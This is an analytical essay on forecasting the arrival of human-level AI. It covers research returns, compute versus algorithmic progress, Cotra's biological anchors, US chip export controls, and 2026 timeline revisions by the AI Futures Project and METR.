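Returns stay above 1 only if labour's share is at least 53% with the highest estimate, or 83% with the lowest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70%, based on American data for all research and development, in a model of technology in general. That share would give returns of 0.8 to 1.3. AI laboratories spend unusually heavily on computing, so the lower share seems more suitable for them. But a laboratory with millions of AI researchers might organise its work very differently, which would make today's share a poor guide.

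Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over those 16 points.

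Even that is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. If people account for a third of research input and the elasticity is 1, a fourfold gain for people raises total research input 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. But the effect per point has been growing. Two of the same researchers, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

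Nobody has resolved the dispute since. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model from October that leaves out experiment compute, but acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to labour and hold back progress.

Ho and Whitfill want laboratories to allocate compute to researchers at random and see how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In the equal-weight formula, though, doubling the researchers alone raises F by 46% at an elasticity of 2, 41% at 1 and 33% at 0.5, and few managers could tell gains that similar apart. Asking about ten times as many researchers would make the gains much easier to distinguish,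 but managers would have less experience to draw on.

### A worked date

Forecasters can get a date without settling all this, by taking growth rates from recent trends. Suppose human-level AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If that run is GPT-6 Astra's, at roughly 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^33 FLOP with today's algorithms. The waiting time in years is

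ln(gap) / (ln(growth in training compute) + ln(growth in efficiency))

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A millionfold increase then takes ln(1,000,000)/ln(15) = 13.8/2.7 = 5.1 years, until late 2031. If compute only doubles each year and efficiency grows 1.7-fold, effective compute grows 3.4-fold a year and the same increase takes 11.3 years, until early 2038.

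The two slower rates should be used together. If compute for experiments also only doubles each year and staff grows by 30%, Ho and Whitfill's weights and returns imply that efficiency growth settles at about 1.7-fold a year. A chip shortage therefore delays the date through both smaller training runs and slower research.

Forecasters who treat compute growth and efficiency growth as independent will underestimate the delay from a compute slowdown. If compute growth drops to twofold a year and efficiency still grows threefold, the wait is 7.7 years. But if efficiency growth falls along with experiment compute, while staff keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, efficiency growth settles at about twofold and the wait is closer to ten years.

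The next table changes the assumptions of the fast case.

| Assumption changed | Wait in years |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| Training compute grows 2-fold a year | 7.7 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 6.9 |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 3.5 |
| The gap is a thousandfold | 2.6 |
| The gap is a billionfold | 7.7 |
| The gap is a trillionfold | 10.2 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, although the lowest covers only the pretraining of small models. Using the highest estimate instead of the lowest makes the forecast date a little over three years earlier. Raising the threshold from a thousand to a billion times today's effective compute delays the date by five years, or by 11 years in the slow case. This millionfold range is modest, given that estimates of the brain's computing speed alone differ by more than a factor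 of 100 billion.

So the threshold affects the date more than any other single assumption. Raising it tenfold adds ten months in the fast-growth case and almost two years in the slow-growth case. Switching both growth rates from the fast case to the slow one adds six years, about as much as raising the threshold ten-million-fold in the fast case.

A single boost from AI agents has less effect than one might expect. Suppose they multiply research labour by ten, and labour and compute then grow at the same rate as before. With returns of 1 and elasticities of 2, 1 and 0.5, efficiency eventually becomes 4.3, 3.2 and 1.8 times as high as it would have been. In the fast case, that brings the date forward by about six, five and three months. A forecaster who expects agents to bring it forward by years has to assume that they keep multiplying as they improve, and has to take a side in the dispute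 over the bottleneck.

### A threshold nobody knows

The main objection to all such models is that nobody knows the threshold E*, or whether today's methods could ever reach it, so the forecast date can only be as accurate as the guess about E*.

Modellers respond by replacing the single threshold with a probability distribution. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if widely used. It started from the finding that language models get better at predicting text, in a regular way, as their training compute grows. The better a model predicts text, the more of its writing a judge has to read to tell it from an expert's. Epoch AI reasoned that if a judge couldn't tell the difference over the length of a scientific paper, the model could probably do scientific work.

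The 80% range for the required length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI also had to estimate how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. It used the median from an internal staff poll, 53 times, and called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. It then combined these figures with the relation between compute and prediction to get a distribution for the threshold.

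It then reduced the probability of low thresholds, because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. It also moved each of its estimates closer to 10^25, treating them as upper limits because developers might find a method that needs less compute than imitating human writing. A threshold of 10^32, for instance, became 10^30.

The model ran many simulations, each with its own threshold, growth rates and limits on spending. Transformative AI arrived by 2030 in 57% of the simulations and by 2100 in 91%. The median year was 2029, but in a tenth of the simulations it did not arrive before 2084. Epoch AI said these results were not its overall view.

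A forecaster who uses a distribution avoids presenting a guess as a date, but the threshold remains just as uncertain, and staff polls are weak evidence of where it lies. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance to a millionfold gap in compute, 25% each to a thousandfold and a billionfold gap, and equal chances to the fast and slow growth rates. Half of the probability then falls within 5.6 years, by mid-2032, and the last eighth comes only after 16.9 years. If the forecaster adds a 20% chance that no amount of compute is enough with present methods, the 50% point moves to 2034.

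## Testing which indicators cause progress

A model like the one above relies on the assumption that extra researchers and chips bring human-level AI closer. Trends alone can't confirm this. PhD counts, chip purchases and test scores have all risen since 2012, but hotel prices in the cities that host NeurIPS have probably risen too, and capping those prices wouldn't delay human-level AI.

An indicator's causal weight is how far the arrival date would move if someone changed that indicator alone. An indicator with no causal weight can still be useful evidence. Hotel prices rise when more people and money enter the field, so a forecaster with nothing else to go on could learn something from them, at least until the mayor's cap stopped them from tracking the field's growth. Forecasters need causal weights to predict the effect of anything that breaks the usual pattern, such as a chip embargo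 or a big new scholarship scheme.

### What would move the date

Money pays for chips and researchers, and public interest draws students who become researchers several years later. Researchers use some of the chips for experiments to find better algorithms and others for training runs. Better algorithms and larger training runs together produce more capable systems. Impressive systems then attract more money and students, which creates a feedback loop.

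The fast case in the worked forecast gives a rough idea of the causal weights. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year in that case. Suppose also that compute accounts for two thirds of research input and people for one third, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and returns to research of 1. If someone doubles one input and keeps it at twice its old trend, the date comes closer by

w × ln(2) / ln(15) years

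where w is 1 for training compute, 2/3 for experiment compute and 1/3 for researchers.

| What doubles | Date comes closer by about |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 months |
| Experiment compute | 2 months |
| All researchers | 1 month |
| One year's AI PhDs | 5 days |

The last row uses the narrow North American count, in which an extra 442 graduates would raise the total since 2010 by 11.5%. The real workforce is much larger, so even five days is probably an overestimate. All the figures are small because effective compute doubles every three months anyway. In the slow case, the figures are a little more than twice as large.

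The number of ML PhDs therefore has little effect on AI progress over a few years. It shares causes with the other indicators, because the funding and excitement that draw people into computing departments also increase spending on chips. Progress in AI also raises the number of PhDs. Doctoral applications have risen sharply since ChatGPT came out in 2022, so a high count around 2030 will partly reflect how exciting AI looked in 2025.

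The effect of increasing compute per researcher depends on how it is increased. In this model, doubling it by buying chips for experiments moves the date two months earlier, while doubling it by dismissing half the researchers delays the date by a month. The ratio also depends on earlier progress, since companies with better systems earn more and can buy more chips.

Training compute has the largest weight in the table, but it is hard to change alone because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to take them from experiments. If the laboratory raises the share of chips used for final training runs from 10% to 20%, experiments lose a ninth of theirs, which cancels about ten days of the three months gained. Companies also tend to pay for bigger runs when their methods look promising, so part of the growth in training compute is a response to progress.

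AlphaGo Zero's result is mainly a measure of the field's progress by 2017 rather than a cause of it. If DeepMind had built the program and kept the scores secret, its researchers would still have had the method, and only the publicity would have been missing. But publicity can bring in money, and many people believe that AlphaGo's matches did so in China.

### AlphaGo and Chinese investment

Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor, tells the strongest version of this story. He calls AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in May 2017 China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Two months after the match, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

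AlphaGo Zero can't have caused China's July 2017 AI development plan, because DeepMind didn't announce the program until three months later. AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie probably didn't cause it either, since officials are unlikely to have started and finished so broad a plan in eight weeks. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, fits the timing better.

The most direct evidence is a *New York Times* report based on interviews with two professors who had advised the government. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, the professors said the defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. CNAS (2017), an article on a think tank's website, makes the stronger claim that the games galvanised politicians to invest. Both articles rely on the same two unnamed people, so they add no evidence beyond the original report. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018)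 more cautiously suggests that Lee Sedol's defeat helped prompt the plan.

The Diplomat also points out that the plan resembles a proposal by Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu. Li called for heavy state investment in AI in 2015, before AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent may also have advised on the plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes Chinese start-ups and investors who shared the worldwide enthusiasm for machine learning. That enthusiasm could have produced both the plan and much of the investment, even without the Go match.

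Nobody knows how much money the plan brought in, either. The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) reports that China received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, against 38% for the United States. But the plan only appeared that July, and the government has never published a clear total for its own spending. An American think tank thought that spending might be far lower than people assumed.

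AlphaGo probably made the plan somewhat more ambitious or brought it forward, but China would probably have pursued AI anyway. Even if the matches had permanently raised the world's research effort and training compute by 10%, human-level AI would arrive less than four weeks sooner, according to the formula above.

### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Researchers have tried to measure how much of AI's progress came from more compute and how much from better algorithms. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula of roughly this form:

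L = a / (N × e^(gt))^α + b / (D × e^(ht))^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training text and t the time in years. The growth rates g and h measure how much more effective each parameter and each word of text becomes per year, and a, b, α and β are constants. The fit suggests that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

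From 2014 to 2023, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while the compute in training runs grew about a millionfold. Measured in powers of ten, compute accounted for 58% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, and attributed 60–95% of the credit to compute scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had used the same method on image recognition. They attributed 25–70% to algorithms and found that compute mattered more in later years.

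These shares are not causal weights, because an input's share can differ from the fraction of progress that would be lost without it. To calculate a Shapley value, researchers add the inputs in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Suppose more compute alone would have raised a test score by 30 points, better algorithms alone by 10, and both together by 60. Compute adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes last, so it gets the average, 40 points, which is two thirds of the gain. Algorithms get the other third. But half the gain would have been lost without better algorithms, and five sixths without more compute. These losses add up to more than the whole gain because each input makes the other more useful.

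Ho and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and better algorithms arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds that companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. The formula overstates the effect of compute if a company trains a bigger model because its algorithm is promising, and understates it if a company trains a smaller one because its better algorithms are enough to beat its rivals.

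Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of training data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He also noticed that β, the exponent, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, while Ho and colleagues got 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. A threefold gain each year would then shrink to 13%, and the fast case's wait would lengthen from 5.1 years to eight. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

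In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, calls the criticism a potentially devastating rebuttal. But several methods point to gains of several times a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better algorithms help equally at every scale. They trained small transformers with and without improvements made since 2017, and compared them with LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the transformer.

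At the smallest scale, the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the transformer, together cut the compute needed about eightfold. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a 22-fold reduction, so combining gains measured one at a time overstates the total. Even after including published estimates for better data and other changes, they could explain a gain of only about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

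The size of training runs seems to explain much of the difference. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a 29th to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to 352-fold. A better balance between network size and the amount of training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer and the better balance, which both help more as training runs grow.

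If training runs had stayed at 10^16 FLOP, the same inventions would have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold. So most of what Ho and colleagues counted as algorithmic progress may have needed growing compute as well as new ideas. More compute alone would not have been enough, since LSTMs with the same compute would have been hundreds of times less efficient.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who used the LSTM as the baseline would therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though the design had not changed.

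Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale conclusive. Ho finds it persuasive but not conclusive, mainly because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five powers of ten. A small error in the slope would therefore change the total a lot. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, gave the total as 6,930.

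Better training data may explain much of the rest. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data has mattered far more than most changes to the algorithms themselves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model designs and training texts from 2019 to 2025. Their results seem to support Millidge, but Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was much less important. Ho thinks data better explains recent gains, because models kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, so money also buys progress in a way that neither PhD counts nor GPU counts include.

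In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyze 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and attribute more of the progress to compute. Compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Among those models, compute grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Algorithms mattered much more among smaller models, and the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

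The result for the best models is the relevant one for predicting when human-level AI will first arrive. But the sample ends before GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so a slightly longer sample might well have given compute a smaller share. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because these companies also chose how much compute to use.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises the question of how far algorithms could advance if the world's total compute stopped growing, which is what forecasters would most like to know. Nobody has run that experiment. The closest case is the US restriction on selling chips to China.

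### Export controls as a natural experiment

Whitfill recommends looking for events that change companies' compute but not the quality of their algorithms. US export controls look like a candidate, though he doesn't mention them, because officials imposed them for political reasons. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. If compute is a major cause of progress, Chinese models should have fallen well behind.

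The usual measure of the gap compares open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to use, with closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. If an open model counts as having caught up only when its central score is higher, the lag is six months. Most of the leading open models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American, but the lag is only a rough guide to the difference between the countries because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has released open ones.

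The difference in compute looks much larger. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Its speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about 16 times as much. If both companies had equally good algorithms and effective compute grew 15-fold a year, DeepSeek would be about a year behind. A lag of four to six months suggests that compute matters less than it does in the model.

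The small gap between Chinese and American models has several other possible explanations. One is distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. If Chinese developers distil American models, they benefit indirectly from American chips, and the gap is weak evidence of how well they would do alone. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, though he notes it isn't the only reason Chinese models have caught up. Like other followers, Chinese developers can also copy published methods.

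The controls also did not fully cut off access to restricted chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Chinese companies that still obtained them, and others that used better software to help train strong models on weaker chips they could buy legally. If a shortage of chips pushes engineers to write more efficient software, the controls change algorithms as well as compute, which violates Whitfill's condition.

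Stockpiles may have delayed the effect of export controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions reports that China stockpiled chip-making equipment and materials because it expected controls. Companies that stockpiled finished chips could have kept training models on them for years.

The true gap may also be wider than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, says the gap on Epoch AI's index has been three to seven months since DeepSeek released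 its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Interconnects adds that such comparisons run the models in simple set-ups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use.

Even with a perfect measure of the gap, estimating the controls' effect would require a comparison from before they took effect. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, an average lag of three months, covers January 2023 to October 2025, when the controls were already in place. The increase from three months to four is consistent with a chip shortage, but it is small and could have other causes.

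At best, the controls show what happens when one country has fewer chips while another keeps producing better models that it can learn from. A forecaster predicting when the first human-level AI will arrive needs to know how having fewer chips would affect the leading companies, which have nobody ahead of them to copy.

### Counting the same money twice

Shared causes matter even to a forecaster who only wants to use the indicators as evidence. Suppose Nadia still thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040. In the same week, she learns that chip purchases have jumped and that universities have added many machine-learning PhD places. She gives each report a likelihood ratio of 3 and multiplies her prior odds of 0.43 by 3 twice, which gives odds of 3.86, or a probability of 79%.

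That is right only if the reports are independent under each hypothesis. Suppose instead that both increases happen if and only if there is a funding boom, which has a probability of 0.6 if AI is coming early and 0.2 if it is coming late. Each report alone still has a ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3. But the probability of seeing both is also 0.6 in the early case and 0.2 in the late case, so together they have a ratio of 3 as well. Her odds rise to 1.29 and her probability to 56%, the same as after the chip report alone.

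Real indicators fall between these extremes. If each one rises 90% of the time during a boom and 10% of the time without one, a single report has a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Two reports have a combined ratio of 2.9, because the second makes a boom more certain, so Nadia should end up at 55%. Multiplying the ratios as if the reports were independent would give 5 and put her at 68%. In practice, she can ask how likely the second report was under each hypothesis, given everything she already knew about funding.

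*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets out three estimates of algorithmic progress, in which the compute required halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is much weaker support for any one rate than it appears, because two of them concern the compute needed to train a model and the other concerns the compute needed to run one. The essay attributes the fall in compute for running models mostly to distillation.

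A causal model can also count the same thing twice. A forecaster might expect training compute to stop growing but assume that efficiency will keep tripling every year, in which case a millionfold increase in effective compute would take 12.6 years. But if 88% of past efficiency gains, measured in orders of magnitude, depended on growing compute, efficiency would grow only about 1.14-fold a year, and the same increase would take more than a century. The wait would be far shorter if researchers found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM.

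## Checking published forecasts against what happened

We can't yet check a forecast of human-level AI by 2050, but most such forecasts contain claims that can be checked much sooner, such as how fast spending on training will grow or how well AI will do on a mathematics test next year. Revisions also help show how well a forecaster weighs evidence. A forecaster who expects to bring their date five years closer next year should do it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions. A slight drift later is normal, because each year without human-level AI rules out the earliest dates in the forecast. Several large revisions in the same direction suggest that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly.

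To score a forecast, people also need to be able to tell whether the predicted event has happened. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, scores its own predictions a year later. According to Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the report scored two of last year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it requires every condition in a prediction to hold. The newest list ends with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly.

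### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on computing power is *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, using biology to guess how much compute that would take with 2020 methods.

Cotra's lowest estimate is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 FLOP. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, covers everything that animals' nervous systems computed over the course of evolution. She gave most of the weight, 65%, to estimates in between, which assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how long it has to act before getting feedback on whether it did well. Training takes fairly little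 if feedback comes within seconds, but vastly more if it takes months or years, as in running a company. Another estimate bases the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra also gave 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

Cotra's median estimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI was about 10^35 FLOP. In her model, better algorithms lower this requirement each year, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets let developers buy more compute. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by about 2050. Cotra warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the charts in isolation.

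Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI had to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the number of operations a brain performs was no better a guide, because AI would use computation in a completely different way and the methods it needed might not exist yet. He also cited an old joke that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, as Cotra had done.

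Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report mainly as a rough bound. He reasoned that if brute-force training on a brain-like scale would be enough, AI probably won't take much longer than the model implies, and a cleverer method would only bring it closer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had already defended the framework in a comment under Cotra's post because it requires few assumptions. He argued that someone who thinks data is the main obstacle can raise the compute requirement and slow its decline, though he thought Cotra's own requirement was much too high.

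This flexibility partly supports Yudkowsky's point. If the framework can fit almost any view, its dates come from the inputs people choose. But "never works" is too strong. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reviews earlier attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, each predicted it for the late 2020s, which was far earlier than most people then expected and still looks possible.

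### Her inputs after six years

Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress now looks like her largest error. Kokotajlo notes in a comment that she assumed the compute requirement would fall by about one power of ten per decade, halving every three years. Ho and colleagues later estimated that it halves every eight months, or falls by four and a half powers of ten per decade. But Whitfill suggests that selection might have inflated their estimated rate about ninefold. If it did, the requirement would fall by only half a power of ten per decade, or about 3.2-fold, and Cotra's assumption would have been too optimistic.

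She also assumed that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI now estimates that the cost is growing 3.5-fold a year.

These differences are enough to move Cotra's date by about twenty years. Suppose the requirement was 10^35 FLOP in 2020 and has fallen threefold a year since, while training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-6 Astra's roughly 10^27 FLOP. Compute then reaches the requirement around the end of 2030. With Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress and the same growth in compute, it does so about five years later. Davidson's model, which took its requirement from hers, gave 2040 when he built it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

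In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) to predict some of the inputs to Cotra's model, including the cost of the largest training run. They expected even slower growth in that cost than Cotra did. Their typical forecast for 2024 was in the tens of millions of dollars, which GPT-4 had probably exceeded before the year began, so Cotra's less cautious forecast was closer. Using the superforecasters' inputs in her model would have pushed her date back by decades.

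None of this tests the 10^35 estimate. GPT-4's training used about 20 times as much compute as her lowest biological estimate without transforming the economy, which counts against that estimate, but no training run has come near her other biological estimates.

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040. She now works at METR, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said in November that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That isn't a new median, and she also asked for much more and better evidence. But both moves were toward shorter timelines, as one would expect if her inputs assumed progress would be slower than it was.

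### Replacing the brain with task lengths

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, published a model that estimates the effective compute needed for advanced AI from METR's time-horizon measurements instead of a comparison with brains. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives AI systems the same tasks, and fits a curve relating a system's success rate to how long people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and a little over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year.

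*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides AI progress into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. When its taste matches the best human researcher's, it is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third stage, takeoff, AI improves itself until it beats top experts at practically every mental task.

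In this model, people and compute determine how fast the field moves towards the target, not how far away the target is, as they did in Pace's sketch. Progress slows if companies run short of chips, money, energy or recruits. Labour here means the staff of a leading AI project, so the number of PhDs that universities award has only an indirect effect. Experiment compute has a larger effect because, once AI writes the code, waiting for chips to run experiments takes up a growing share of the time, and further gains in coding help less and less.

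In the new model, full coding automation arrives around 2032, three to five years later than in the group's previous model. The change came mostly from the modelling and much less from new data, as the group had become more sceptical of large AI speedups to research before coding was fully automated. Lifland then set his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, partly because allowing for unknown mistakes had worked well in his previous forecast. His 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085.

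### What moved the dates in 2026

The first revisions came within months, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, faster than the group had assumed.

Nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder needs. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach a working month (167 hours) about 13 months later, a working year after 28 months and ten working years after 41. The trend therefore supports dates from mid-2027 to late 2029, depending on the horizon required. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and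 colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

By August the group had added two other indicators. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of one means no help. Suppose engineers are 1.5 times as fast with AI, the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 5. The extra has to grow from 0.5 to 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. With a threshold of 9, it takes two years. The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to the threshold, but it depends on knowing today's uplift, and most figures for that come from asking engineers,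 who have overestimated it before.

The other new indicator is revenue. The December model's documentation already included a crude extrapolation: a leading company earning $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a self-report. But it is unclear what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI, and every earlier fast-growing industry has levelled off. Together, the new methods made the August dates only slightly earlier.

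METR estimated a much larger effect in its November report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employees using the best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive, on average, as without AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

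Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had not predicted this. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying his previous median was around 2030.

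They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending the automation levels that Anthropic published gives late 2027, and self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their own model that showed the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median moved earlier, to February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May moved the dates later again. Most of these methods use figures about Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it looks.

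The filtered model deserves the most suspicion. Filtering is the right procedure if the model is basically sound, but the model gave this observation a probability of only 4%, which is also evidence that it isn't sound. Suppose a reader thought in August that the model had a 20% chance of being badly wrong, and that in this case a 1.7-fold speed-up had a probability of 20%. After seeing the speed-up, the reader should raise the chance that the model is badly wrong to 56%. The model could be wrong in either direction. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations and reached no firm conclusion.

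### Doubts about the November evidence

METR's estimate may be inaccurate, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but later changed his mind about what follows from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect human-level AI to take decades often grant that AI will automate AI research but think the hard part is collecting data in every other field, so nothing in METR's report should change their minds.

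He also thinks experiment compute is a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is separate from experiment compute, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen steeply. If AI explains only 40% of the extra speed, its contribution falls from 1.7-fold to about 1.4-fold, and the case for 2027 becomes much weaker.

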